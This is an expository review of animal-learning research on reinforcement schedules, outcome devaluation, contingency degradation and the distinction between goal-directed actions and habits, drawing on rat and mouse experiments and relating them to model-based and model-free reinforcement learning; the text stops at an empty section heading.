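# Reinforcement schedules, action-outcome contingency and goal-directed control

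## Goal-directed actions, habits and the test that separates them

A reinforcement schedule is a rule that determines when an action earns a reward. Psychologists use these schedules to study instrumental action, which is behaviour that an animal or a person learns because of what follows it. The usual subject is a hungry rat or mouse in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. In free-operant training, the most common method, the animal can press the lever at any time, and the schedule determines which presses produce food, called the outcome or reinforcer. Since the early 1980s, much of this research has examined whether the animal presses to get the outcome or out of habit, which depends partly on the schedule.

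### Two explanations of a lever press

Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for food pellets over several days and now presses it steadily. The press is a goal-directed action if the rat presses because it wants the pellets and believes that pressing produces them. It is a habit if the sight of the lever and chamber triggers the press without any thought of food, through a connection that past pellets strengthened. Watching the rat for longer won't show which it is, because the rat will press either way as long as it stays hungry and the pellets keep coming.

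Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended a test they had proposed five years earlier for whether an action is goal-directed. To qualify, the action must rest on a belief and a desire that fit together. Under the belief criterion, the action depends on a belief that it causes the outcome, so it should change when the causal relation changes. Under the desire criterion, it depends on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, so it should change when that desire changes.

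Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the test for goal-directed action. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. Pecking died out, as it should if the bird had been pecking to get food. But once the bird stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned, lost the bird its food and died out once more. A bird that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would have no reason to start again just when it had been fed for not pecking. Heyes and Dickinson insist on strict criteria because people attribute beliefs and desires so freely, even to a sunflower turning to the light.

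### The devaluation test

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion, though an animal can pass only if it also knows what its action produces. After training, the experimenter makes the outcome unwanted and then checks whether the animal performs the action less. Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave the classic demonstration in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, and Perez and Dickinson (2019) use this experiment to explain the method in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*.

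Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free, whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the other. The experimenters then withdrew the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This food was the earned pellet for the experimental group and the free pellet for the control group. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned pellet pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free one.

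The rats in the experimental group learned to press the lever while they still liked the pellets, and developed the aversion later, when no lever was present. They had therefore never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked. To press less at the test, they had to combine their knowledge that pressing produced the pellets with their separately learned aversion to them. If the pellets had merely strengthened pressing, without the rats learning what pressing produced, the aversion should have made no difference.

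This reasoning fails if the test includes pellets. A rat acting purely from habit would press, taste the food it now dislikes, and press less from then on, because the bad taste would weaken the habit directly. After a few minutes, its behaviour would look goal-directed. An extinction test, which omits the pellets, prevents this, so any difference between the groups has to come from earlier learning.

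The free pellet also controls for other effects of illness. Illness might make a rat sluggish, reduce its appetite in general or make it dislike the chamber where it used to eat. These effects would apply equally to the control rats, which had also fallen ill and developed an aversion to a food they used to receive there. The groups differed only in whether that food was the one that pressing had produced. The control rats could still have acquired a weaker aversion, so Adams and Dickinson let the rats relearn the response afterwards and found that the two aversions were comparably strong.

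*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a simpler design that many later experiments use. One group receives the food paired with lithium chloride, a drug that causes sickness, and the other receives the food and the drug on separate days. In a quicker variant, the animal eats its fill of the earned food, or of another food for comparison, just before the test. Researchers have since found devaluation effects in monkeys and people too. Earlier attempts with rats had all failed, however, probably because they used a different schedule.

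### Habits, and the computational version of the distinction

When devaluation has no effect, the usual explanation is a stimulus-response association. This idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the association between a situation and the response the animal made in it. After learning, the lever prompts the rat to press, but nothing in the association represents the pellet. The rat therefore keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if someone offered it.

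The two forms of control probably develop side by side. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe the standard theory that animals form both response-outcome and stimulus-response associations during training, and that the stimulus-response associations can take over with repetition. Brain research supports the distinction between the two forms. Disabling the inner part of a rat's dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, leaves the animal pressing the lever by habit, while disabling the outer part makes habitual pressing goal-directed again.

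Since the 2000s many researchers have restated the distinction in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the two terms that matter here. A model-based learner has an internal model of what each action leads to and how rewarding each result is, and it works out the value of an action from that model. A model-free learner has no such model. In the commonest version it stores a value for each action and corrects the value after each experience. In the simplest case, where nothing further follows the reward, the correction is

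Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the reward that the last press brought, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected.

Suppose one press in ten earns a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. A model-based learner multiplies the chance of a pellet by its value and gets 0.1. A model-free learner reaches roughly 0.1 by averaging over many presses. If an aversion then reduces the pellet's value to 0, the model-based learner recalculates and gets 0 before touching the lever. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 0.1 because no press has yet produced a pellet it dislikes. During the extinction test, that value falls with every unrewarded press, but it falls in the same way for a control animal without the aversion, so the two groups do not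 differ.

Goal-directed action partly corresponds to model-based learning, and habit to model-free learning, but the pairs are not equivalent, although much of the literature treats them that way. A model-free learner still chooses the action with the higher value, whereas a stimulus-response habit contains no estimate of value. Watson and colleagues report a proposal by Miller and co-workers that builds on this difference. It holds that model-based and model-free computation both belong to goal-directed control, and that habits come from repeating a movement, regardless of what it earned. The proposal has little direct experimental support so far.

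The other mismatch is that an animal could pass the test without a step-by-step model of its world. Carvalho and colleagues discuss the successor representation, which stores how much the learner can expect to visit each future situation if it keeps behaving the same way, with sooner visits counting for more. Multiplying these stored expectations by the current worth of each situation gives an up-to-date value. A rat that had stored only "pressing tends to be followed by sugar pellets" would therefore stop pressing after devaluation. Passing the devaluation test is good evidence that the animal knows the outcome of its action, but weaker evidence that it plans.

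### Contingency and contiguity

Two features of an animal's experience could teach it that pressing produces pellets, and people easily confuse them. Contiguity is how closely the outcome follows the action in time. Contingency is how much the outcome depends on the action, and its simplest formal measure is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without the action.

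At a pedestrian crossing where the lights run on a fixed timer and the button is a dummy, a pedestrian may press the button and see the light change a second later. Contiguity is then nearly perfect, but contingency is zero because the light would have changed anyway. If the light at another crossing changes only when someone presses the button, but takes forty seconds to do so, contingency is complete and contiguity is poor. In most lever-press training the two go together, since the pellet drops at once after a press and never drops without one, and separating them takes special arrangements. One such arrangement, contingency degradation, tests the belief criterion by also giving pellets when the animal has not pressed. Most habit research relies on devaluation instead.

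### What a failed test can mean

A selective drop in pressing for the devalued food is hard to explain unless the animal knows what its pressing earns. The absence of a drop is the usual evidence for habit, but it is much easier to obtain. Watson and colleagues point out that this makes habit a null result, a failure to find a difference between groups. Animal studies are often small enough to miss a real difference. Even a true absence need not mean habit, because the animal may be confused, trying out other responses, or unaware of which outcome its action produced. Group averages can also hide insensitivity to devaluation. In one experiment with people working for food, about two thirds responded almost equally for devalued and valued food, but the remaining third were sensitive enough to make the group look goal-directed.

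There is little direct evidence that a stimulus triggers a response, and the psychologist Jan De Houwer doubts that stimulus-response associations are needed to explain behaviour at all. Regular cinema-goers will eat stale popcorn in a cinema, which looks like habit, but perhaps they think any popcorn completes the evening. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of four signals, some with brief practice and some over 4,000 trials, and then two of the keys swapped places. With only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, the heavily practised people tended to press the old key, but with more time they pressed the correct one. It is hard to see what goal the old key could have served, so this result is harder than the popcorn to explain without such associations.

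Devaluation can also fail without the experimenter noticing. Heyes and Dickinson concede that a negative result may only mean that the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing. For example, a shift from hunger to thirst, which one would expect to change a rat's desire for sugar solution, changes its lever pressing only if the rat has previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rat has to learn what they are worth to it in that state. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, call this incentive learning and review similar findings for illness. After a single pairing of sucrose with sickness, rats reduced their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

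Robert Rescorla, however, found that a single pairing was enough in his rats, without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the apparatus was responsible, because rats in their own earlier experiments had to push open a flap to reach the food after pressing, and Rescorla's chambers had no flap. So they trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order, which was reversed for half the rats. After one pairing with illness, the action nearest the reward declined but the earlier one did not. In a second experiment, the earlier action also declined after the rats tasted the sucrose again. A researcher who omits that second taste may therefore record a habit when the rat has not yet learned that it dislikes the sucrose.

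The standard safeguard is to show that the aversion took hold. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, rats with an aversion ate far fewer sucrose pellets than control rats but pressed just as much in the extinction test. When presses earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. They also chose the correct lever for each signal throughout, which counts against general confusion. These results don't establish that the rats knew, during the extinction test, what their presses used to earn. Testing other animals after less training can help, since sensitivity to the aversion at that stage would show that the training does teach animals what their presses earn.

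The test has to leave out the outcomes, so the animal also learns that pressing no longer works. A procedure meant to change only how much the animal wants the outcome therefore begins to change what it believes about pressing. Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, trained mice for a week to press for sucrose, then gave each mouse two ten-minute tests without reward on successive days. Before one test the mouse had an hour's free access to sucrose, and before the other an hour's access to ordinary chow, with half the mice assigned to each order. Test order explained the fall in pressing better than which food the mouse had just eaten. If every mouse had taken the sucrose test second, the fall would have looked like goal-directed control. Within a single test, the difference between valued and devalued responding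 also tends to shrink as pressing declines, and Watson and colleagues warn that the conclusion can therefore depend on which part of the test a researcher analyses.

The test can also make a real habit disappear. Habits are tied to the place where the animal learned them, and Bouton reviews evidence that a change of context can restore goal-directed control. If the animal notices that the test differs from training, perhaps because there is a second lever, it may start attending to outcomes again and pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

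## Ratio and interval schedules and their effect on devaluation sensitivity

Perez and Dickinson point out that the failed attempts to show a devaluation effect in rats, published between 1974 and 1980, all used an interval schedule, whereas the successful experiments of Adams and Dickinson (1981) used a ratio schedule. Nelson (2006) describes one of the failures in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Christopher Adams gave rats a session in which every press earned a sucrose pellet, then four half-hour sessions on an interval schedule that made a pellet available about once a minute. An aversion to the pellets did not affect pressing in the extinction test, but it did once presses earned pellets again. In the 1981 experiments, rats earned 50 pellets with one press each and 50 more on a ratio schedule that rewarded about one press in nine. The experiments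 also differed in how long training lasted, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the schedule mattered.

### Sources that deplete and sources that do not

A ratio schedule resembles a food source that does not run down, because every response has the same chance of success, no matter how recently a response was last rewarded. On a random ratio 20 (RR 20) schedule, each press has a one in twenty chance of producing a pellet.

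An interval schedule imitates a source that empties and refills, such as a flower that produces nectar. An insect that has just drained the flower gains nothing by probing it again at once. If it comes back later, there will probably be nectar, which will stay there until the insect takes it. On a random interval 60-second schedule (RI 60 s), a pellet has a one in sixty chance of becoming available each second, and it then remains available until the animal's next press.

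Many experiments use variable ratio (VR) or variable interval (VI) schedules, in which the number of presses or the length of the wait varies around a stated average. Random schedules are idealised versions of these, and the difference matters little here.

On both ratio and interval schedules, the probability of a pellet without a press is zero, so the simple measure of contingency reduces to the probability that a press produces a pellet. An experimenter can easily make that probability equal on the two schedules. If the schedules still have different effects, the cause must be something this measure leaves out. Perez and Dickinson discuss two possible causes.

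### What extra pressing earns

The first is the feedback function, the curve that relates the rate of responding to the rate of reward. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line:

Y = nB

where Y is the number of rewards per minute, B is the number of presses per minute, and n is the chance that a press pays. On RR 20, n is 0.05, so a rat that presses 30 times a minute earns 1.5 pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times earns 3.

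For an interval schedule the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Researchers still debate its exact form, but a widely accepted version is

Y = B/(tB + a)

where t is the average interval the experimenter has set, in minutes, and a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. If the presses are scattered at random in time, a equals 1, and the formula is then easy to derive. After each pellet the rat waits t minutes on average for the next one to become available, and then another 1/B minutes on average until it happens to press. The average time between pellets is t + 1/B, and one divided by that is B/(tB + 1).

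On an RI 60 s schedule, t is 1 minute. Thirty presses a minute earn 30/31, or 0.97, pellets a minute, and sixty earn 60/61, or 0.98. Doubling the press rate therefore increases the reward rate by less than 2%.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute on RR 20 | Pellets per minute on RI 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

The formula fits data from real rats quite well. Nelson's rats on an RI 30 s schedule pressed 13.75 times a minute on average and earned 1.77 rewards a minute. With t at 0.5 and a at 1, the formula gives 1.75. The rats pressed slowly compared with the rates in the table, but they were already earning close to the maximum of 2 rewards a minute, so pressing twice as often would have raised their earnings by only about 7%.

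An animal on an interval schedule can still learn that pressing affects reward if it presses slowly enough, because at low press rates the reward rate rises steeply with pressing. On an RI 60 s schedule, going from one press a minute to two raises the reward rate by a third. But hungry animals rarely press that slowly for long once they have learned to press.

### What waiting earns

The second candidate concerns the inter-response time, the pause between one response and the next. On an interval schedule, a press after a long pause is more likely to earn a pellet, because a pellet has had more time to become available. On RI 60 s, the chance is about 1.7% after a one-second pause, 15% after ten seconds and 63% after a minute. On RR 20, it is 5% regardless of the pause.

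On an interval schedule, each press is more likely to be rewarded when the animal presses slowly. This offers a simple explanation for the old finding that animals press more slowly on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. If a reward strengthens whatever came just before it, including the pause, then interval schedules strengthen long pauses. This explanation doesn't require the animal to notice its overall rate of reward.

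Both features arise because the source needs time to refill, so they occur together on every ordinary interval schedule. An experimenter who compares a ratio schedule with an interval schedule therefore changes both at once.

### The 1983 experiment

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams made the first direct comparison of devaluation after ratio and interval training in *The effect of the instrumental training contingency on susceptibility to reinforcer devaluation* (1983). Because rats on different schedules also end up with different amounts of reward per press and per minute, the experimenters used yoking, in which the behaviour of one "master" animal determines the reward conditions for another. After initial training in which every press earned a reward, four groups of rats each had two sessions on their schedule, earning 30 rewards in each.

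One pair of groups had the same probability of reward per press. The masters worked on a random interval schedule, and the experimenters set the ratio for the yoked rats to match the number of presses the masters had made per pellet. If an interval rat made twelve presses for each pellet, the matching ratio schedule would reward one press in twelve. The other pair had the same rate of reward over time. Its masters worked on a random ratio schedule, and the times between their pellets set the intervals at which pellets became available to the yoked rats.

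In both pairs, ratio-trained rats pressed less if their food had been devalued than if it had not. Devaluation had no such effect in the interval-trained rats. This null result is more convincing than most because the same procedure reduced pressing in ratio-trained rats that had earned the same number of rewards.

The probability-matched pair rules out the idea that ratio-trained rats know more about their outcome because their presses succeed more often. They could still have been earning pellets faster, since pressing faster on a ratio schedule produces pellets sooner. The rate-matched pair rules this out as an explanation, but its results are harder for some theories to accommodate. The interval-trained rats pressed more slowly for the same number of pellets per minute, so each of their presses was more likely to produce a pellet. Yet the ratio-trained rats were the ones that remained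 sensitive to the value of the food.

Perez and Dickinson take this as evidence against both associative and model-based theories. In associative theories, a more probable outcome strengthens the link between the response and the outcome, while in model-based theories it raises the value of the action. Neither explains why a lower probability should go with stronger goal-directed control. A defender of either could reply that probability determines how strongly the animal responds, while another factor determines which of the two systems is in charge, but they would then need to identify that factor.

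Neither kind of yoking equalises how fast the animals press. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) cites a series of experiments, including the 1983 one, in which ratio-trained subjects responded faster even when the probability of reward was matched. So in both of the 1983 comparisons, the goal-directed rats probably also pressed faster. Fast pressing might have kept them sensitive to devaluation, whatever the schedule, though later experiments with mice give some reason to doubt this.

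### Replications in mice, and a failure in rats

Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, trained 23 mice on two levers, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate pellets, in separate daily sessions. After six days in which every press produced a pellet, one group moved through RR 5 and RR 10 to RR 20, and the other through RI 15 s and RI 30 s to RI 60 s. Training on these schedules lasted fourteen days. Each mouse then ate one of the two foods freely for an hour, followed by a ten-minute test with both levers present and no pellets. The ratio-trained mice pressed less on the lever that had produced the food they had just eaten. The interval-trained mice showed no reliable difference in pressing between the levers.

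The two groups of mice pressed at similar rates throughout training, so faster pressing can't explain the ratio group's sensitivity to devaluation here. The evidence that the schedules had different effects is limited, however. Wiltgen and colleagues found a significant devaluation effect in the ratio group and a non-significant one in the interval group, but did not report a direct test of the difference between them. With eleven mice in each group at the test, they could easily have missed a modest effect in the interval group.

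Schreiner and Gremel (2018), in *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, compared sensitivity to devaluation after ratio and interval training, with mixed results. They trained separate groups of mice to press a single lever, mostly on RR 20 or RI 60 s. Each mouse then had two five-minute tests without reward, one after eating the food it had earned in training and one after eating a different food. Both tests also included a lever the mouse had never seen. Eating the earned food significantly reduced pressing on the trained lever in the ratio group (p = 0.01) but not in the interval group (p = 0.23). With both levers combined, the effect of devaluation did not differ significantly between schedules (p = 0.11). However, devaluation did not affect pressing on the new lever, as expected for a lever that had never produced food, so combining the levers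 dilutes the effect. The schedules did differ when the analysis accounted for which lever the mice were pressing (p = 0.004).

In this experiment the ratio-trained mice did press faster during training. Schreiner and Gremel therefore checked whether the fastest mice were also the most sensitive to devaluation, and found no significant relation. That analysis included only eleven mice, too few to rule out a relation.

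Perez and Dickinson also count a 2013 experiment by Christina Gremel and Rui Costa among the replications. Each mouse pressed the same lever for the same food in two surroundings that it could tell apart, on a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. After the mouse had eaten its fill of that food, its pressing was more sensitive to the devaluation in the ratio surroundings than in the interval surroundings. Because each mouse was compared with itself, any differences between mice in how prone they were to habits, or how easily they were put off a food, cannot explain the result.

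Nelson's thesis is the main study that did not find a difference in devaluation sensitivity between ratio and interval schedules. One experiment trained 48 rats on RI 30 s. Another trained 48 rats on RR 8, a ratio chosen because the rats on the interval schedule had pressed about eight times per reward. In each experiment, a third of the rats earned 120 rewards on the schedule, a third earned 240 and a third earned 360. Before a ten-minute extinction test, half of each group ate their fill of the food they had earned, and the other half ate their fill of a different food.

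On both schedules, the rats that had earned 120 or 240 rewards pressed less for the devalued food, and the rats that had earned 360 did not. Devaluation made every group less likely to visit the food tray, so the food had lost its appeal even for the rats with the most training. Nelson's comparison between the schedules is indirect, because the two experiments were run separately, and steps of 120 rewards could hide a small difference in how soon habits appear. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with those of 1983. If 60 rewards on an interval schedule were enough to remove sensitivity to devaluation in 1983, Nelson's interval-trained rats should not have kept it after 240.

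The ratio results in the thesis also count against some researchers' stronger claim that animals cannot form habits on ratio schedules. Nelson cites a 2003 experiment by Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau as another example. Their rats had both interval and ratio training, and the last five sessions used a ratio schedule that rewarded about one press in twenty. The rats were still insensitive to devaluation afterwards.

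Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice whose heads were held still so that researchers could later record from their brains while they pressed. Every mouse went from one reward per press to an interval schedule, with either two or seven days at VI 30 s. Pressing fell after devaluation in the mice with two days of this training, but not in those with seven. Manusky and colleagues deliberately kept the schedule the same for both groups, so the experiment compares amounts of training rather than ratio and interval schedules. The results are consistent with Nelson's finding that animals can spend some time on an interval schedule and still be goal-directed.

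The schedule probably affects how soon or how readily an animal comes to press out of habit, but other features of the training can outweigh it. The 1983 experiment is still the best evidence that the schedule itself matters, because it used yoking to match reward. The mouse experiments also support this conclusion, but they matched reward less carefully.

### Do rewarded pauses explain the difference?

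To find out which of the two features of interval schedules matters, an experimenter has to separate them. The regulated-probability interval schedule, which Kuch and Platt designed in 1976, does this by removing the reward for pausing while keeping the rate of reward fixed. A computer tracks how fast the animal has been pressing and sets the chance that the next press will pay at

P = D/(mt)

where D is the time the animal took over its last m pauses and t is the scheduled interval between rewards.

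On a schedule with an interval of 60 seconds and a memory of 50 pauses, a rat that has been pressing every two seconds took 100 seconds over its last 50 pauses. Its next press therefore has a 100/(50 × 60), or one in thirty, chance of earning a pellet. It makes thirty presses a minute, so it earns one pellet a minute on average. If it speeds up to a press every second, the chance gradually falls to one in sixty, and it still earns one pellet a minute. If the original rat pauses once for ten seconds instead of two, the 50-pause total grows by eight seconds and the chance rises from 3.3% to just 3.6%. On an ordinary RI 60 s schedule, the same pause would raise the chance from 3.3% to about 15%.

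On the regulated schedule, therefore, pressing faster earns no more food, as on an interval schedule, and a long pause earns almost nothing extra, as on a ratio schedule. If interval-trained animals press slowly because their pauses are rewarded, animals on the regulated schedule should press as fast as ratio-trained animals. If interval-trained animals press slowly because extra presses bring no extra food, animals on the regulated schedule should also press slowly.

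Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Dawson and Dickinson (1990) trained rats to pull a chain, in groups of three matched for reward rate. The rats on the regulated schedule pulled faster than those on the ordinary interval schedule but more slowly than those on the ratio schedule, as expected if both features mattered. Tanno and Sakagami (2008) trained four rats to press a lever on all three schedules, and found similar rates on the ratio and regulated schedules and a lower rate on the interval schedule. The reward for pausing can explain that pattern on its own.

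Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 rats pressing levers, twelve to a group. In the first phase, one group worked on RR 20 and a second on a regulated schedule yoked to the first group's rate of reward. A third group worked on RR 10, to check that the rats would press faster when presses were rewarded more often, and they did. After ten sessions, the RR 20 and regulated groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.17). In the second phase, the RR 10 group moved to an ordinary interval schedule, again yoked to the RR 20 group's reward rate, and ended up pressing more slowly than both other groups.

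Pérez and colleagues also confirmed that the schedules had worked as intended. On the interval schedule, the pauses before rewarded presses averaged 3.3 seconds longer than the rats' pauses in general. On the other two schedules, the pauses before rewarded presses were shorter than the rats' pauses in general, perhaps because the rats had begun to press in rapid bursts and earned many of their rewards during these bursts.

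These results favour the explanation by pauses, at least for how fast rats press a lever, but there are two reasons for caution. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that the analysis treated each rat's last three sessions as separate observations. This makes a difference look more reliable than it should with twelve rats per group, and even so, the difference between the interval and regulated groups was only moderately significant (p = 0.03). The interval group had also just moved from a schedule that delivered about 3.6 pellets a minute to one that delivered 1.6. Pérez and colleagues gave all the rats three sessions of free pellets between the phases to limit carry-over, but some of the interval group's slowness could still have been a reaction to the drop in reward.

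Pérez and colleagues suggest another explanation for finding no difference between the ratio and regulated groups. Their rats may have pressed too steadily, and earned rewards too rarely, to experience the advantage of the ratio schedule, since a rat can only discover that faster pressing earns more rewards if its rate of pressing varies. They speculate that chain pulling in the 1990 experiment was more variable, possibly because of the home-made switch from which the chains hung.

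A larger gap is that Pérez and colleagues measured how fast the rats pressed but did not devalue the food. Both goal-directed and habitual animals can press slowly or quickly, so the cause of the difference in speed need not explain the difference in sensitivity to devaluation. A devaluation test after training on a regulated schedule would be more informative. If interval-trained animals are insensitive because they are rewarded for pausing, removing that reward should restore their sensitivity.

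Perez and Dickinson doubt that interval schedules produce habits by rewarding long pauses, because of an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) in which rats chose between two levers that produced different foods. Both levers were on interval schedules, and so rewarded long pauses, yet the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Rats that had the same interval training on a single lever, and received the second food free, were not sensitive to it. The reward for pausing was the same in both groups, so it can't have been sufficient to produce a habit. The flat feedback function of interval schedules is therefore the more plausible cause, and the rate-correlation theory is based on it.

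## Contingency degradation and the rival explanations of it

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. If an animal presses a lever because it believes pressing produces pellets, it should press less once pellets come just as often without a press. Animals generally do press less, but free pellets could reduce pressing in several ways, not all of which involve a belief about what pressing causes.

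### The probability difference

With O for the outcome and A for the action, the simple measure of contingency is

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|no A)

The formula requires separate occasions on which the animal either acts or doesn't, but free-operant training has no such trials. Experimenters therefore divide the session into short periods, usually one second long, and set one probability of reward for periods with a press and another for periods without one.

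| Chance of a pellet in a second with a press | Chance in a second without a press | ΔP | Pellets per minute if the rat never presses | Pellets per minute if it presses in half the seconds | Pellets per minute if it presses in every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the probability of a pellet is 0.05 in a second with a press and 0 in a second without one, the schedule is almost the same as RR 20, and every pellet depends on a press. Adding free pellets with probability 0.05 in seconds without a press brings ΔP to zero, and the rat gets three pellets a minute on average whatever it does. Presses still produce food as often and as promptly as before, so contiguity hasn't changed. In an omission schedule, pellets come only in seconds without a press, so ΔP is negative and each press loses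 the rat a chance of food.

The measure came from research on Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal predicts an outcome that the animal does nothing to earn. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, found that a tone became frightening if shocks occurred only during the tone, but not if they were equally likely without it. The probability of shock during the tone was the same in both cases, so pairing the tone with shock was not enough to make it frightening.

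Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, applied the idea to lever pressing in thirsty rats working for water. The rats pressed steadily when each second with a press had a 0.05 chance of producing water and seconds without a press produced none. When Hammond raised the chance of water in seconds without a press to 0.05 as well, pressing fell to a low rate, although a press was still as likely to produce water as before. Pressing recovered when the free water stopped.

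One weakness of ΔP is that its value depends on how the experimenter divides up time. A pellet that drops just over a second after a press may count as free, even though the rat may well connect it with the press. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, point out that ΔP ignores timing and works well only when events come in distinct trials.

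### Free food of a different kind

Hammond's result doesn't show that the rats had learned anything about cause and effect, because free water also takes time to drink, draws the rat away from the lever, and reduces thirst. To control for these effects, later experimenters used two actions and two foods. *Outcome-selective effects of intertrial reinforcement in a Pavlovian appetitive conditioning paradigm* (Delamater, 1995) describes an early example by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla. Their rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, such as pellets and sucrose. The experimenters then also delivered one of the foods when the rats were doing neither. The action that earned this food declined more than the other.

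Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson published the best-known version of the contingency degradation procedure in 1998, and many laboratories now use a similar one. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives the usual probabilities. Rats had learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets, in separate daily sessions. During degradation, each second with a press had a 0.05 chance of producing that lever's pellet, and each second without a press had a 0.05 chance of producing a free pellet, which was the same kind in both sessions. If the free pellets were chocolate, the contingency for the chocolate lever was zero, while grain still came only from pressing the grain lever.

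Free pellets arrive at the same rate in both sessions, so the rat spends equal time eating them and gets equally full in each. If free food reduced pressing only by keeping the rat busy or filling it up, both actions should decline equally. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiment, as in Colwill and Rescorla's, healthy rats cut back more on the action whose food was also given free.

In this control, free pellets come only in seconds without a press, so a rat pressing the grain lever gives up a 0.05 chance of chocolate for a 0.05 chance of grain. Pressing doesn't increase the total food in either session. If "outcome" meant food in general, ΔP would be zero for both levers, and a rat that cared only about quantity would have no reason to press either. A rat that presses the grain lever more must therefore distinguish between the foods. It may also like variety. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior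 Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, which used a similar procedure with marmosets, notes that a monkey that kept responding in the non-degraded sessions could get two juices instead of one. A taste for variety would not undermine the test, since the monkey would still have to know which juice its action produced.

Satiety for one particular food is a more serious problem. A rat that gets chocolate pellets both free and by pressing a lever may tire of chocolate, and the experiment would then have devalued the outcome by accident. Delamater thinks this is unlikely in similar experiments, because the animals received few rewards per session and readily ate them, and because such satiety usually has small effects. A test without food on a later day is a better safeguard, since the rat is hungry again and has eaten neither of the two foods that day.

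*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recounts Balleine and Dickinson's finding that rats with damage to the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, became insensitive to devaluation but remained sensitive to degradation. If they had used only one of these tests, they could have concluded that the region is essential for goal-directed action or that it is irrelevant, depending on which test they chose.

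### Three explanations

On the causal account, the rat stops pressing because it learns that pressing makes no difference to whether pellets arrive. This is the only one of the three explanations on which degradation tests what the rat believes.

According to the context-competition account, the rat learns to expect pellets from the chamber itself. Since the chamber is also present when the rat presses, the rat comes to associate the pellets with the chamber instead of with pressing. This account doesn't require the rat to compare what happens with and without a press.

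According to the response-competition account, free food draws the rat to the tray, and the rat can't press the lever while it waits there. The rat doesn't have to learn anything new about pressing, and its knowledge of what pressing earns may be intact.

The experiments with two foods already count against response competition, because free food of either kind should draw the rat to the tray. Tests without food give further evidence against it, since there is nothing to collect. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model*, 17 control rats still pressed the non-degraded lever more than the degraded one in such a test (p = 0.001). *Updating of action–outcome associations is prevented by inactivation* compared groups and found a similar result. Control rats that had received pellets regardless of their pressing made fewer presses in the extinction test than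 rats whose pellets had depended on pressing (p = 0.018).

Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, measured visits to the food tray directly. After interval training, half their rats moved to an omission schedule, which delivered a pellet whenever 20 seconds had passed without a press. Each of the other rats was yoked to one of these and received pellets at the same times, regardless of its own behavior. Healthy rats in both conditions pressed less and less over the session, but their visits to the tray did not change reliably. Only three of the 28 rats showed a significant tendency to press less in the minutes when they visited the tray more, and five showed the opposite.

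A stronger argument comes from rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. They learned to hold back on the omission schedule, but they kept pressing when pellets came whether or not they pressed. They ate the free pellets and went back to the lever. Collecting and eating free food therefore isn't enough to stop pressing, at least in these animals.

Response competition could still explain part of the decline while free food is arriving. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, all the rats pressed less for the degraded food during degradation, including those given a drug that disrupted a pathway between the thalamus and the cortex. In a later choice test without food, only the rats not given the drug still pressed less for it. Pressing less for the degraded food during degradation is therefore weaker evidence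 of lasting knowledge than doing so in a later test.

### How the context takes the credit

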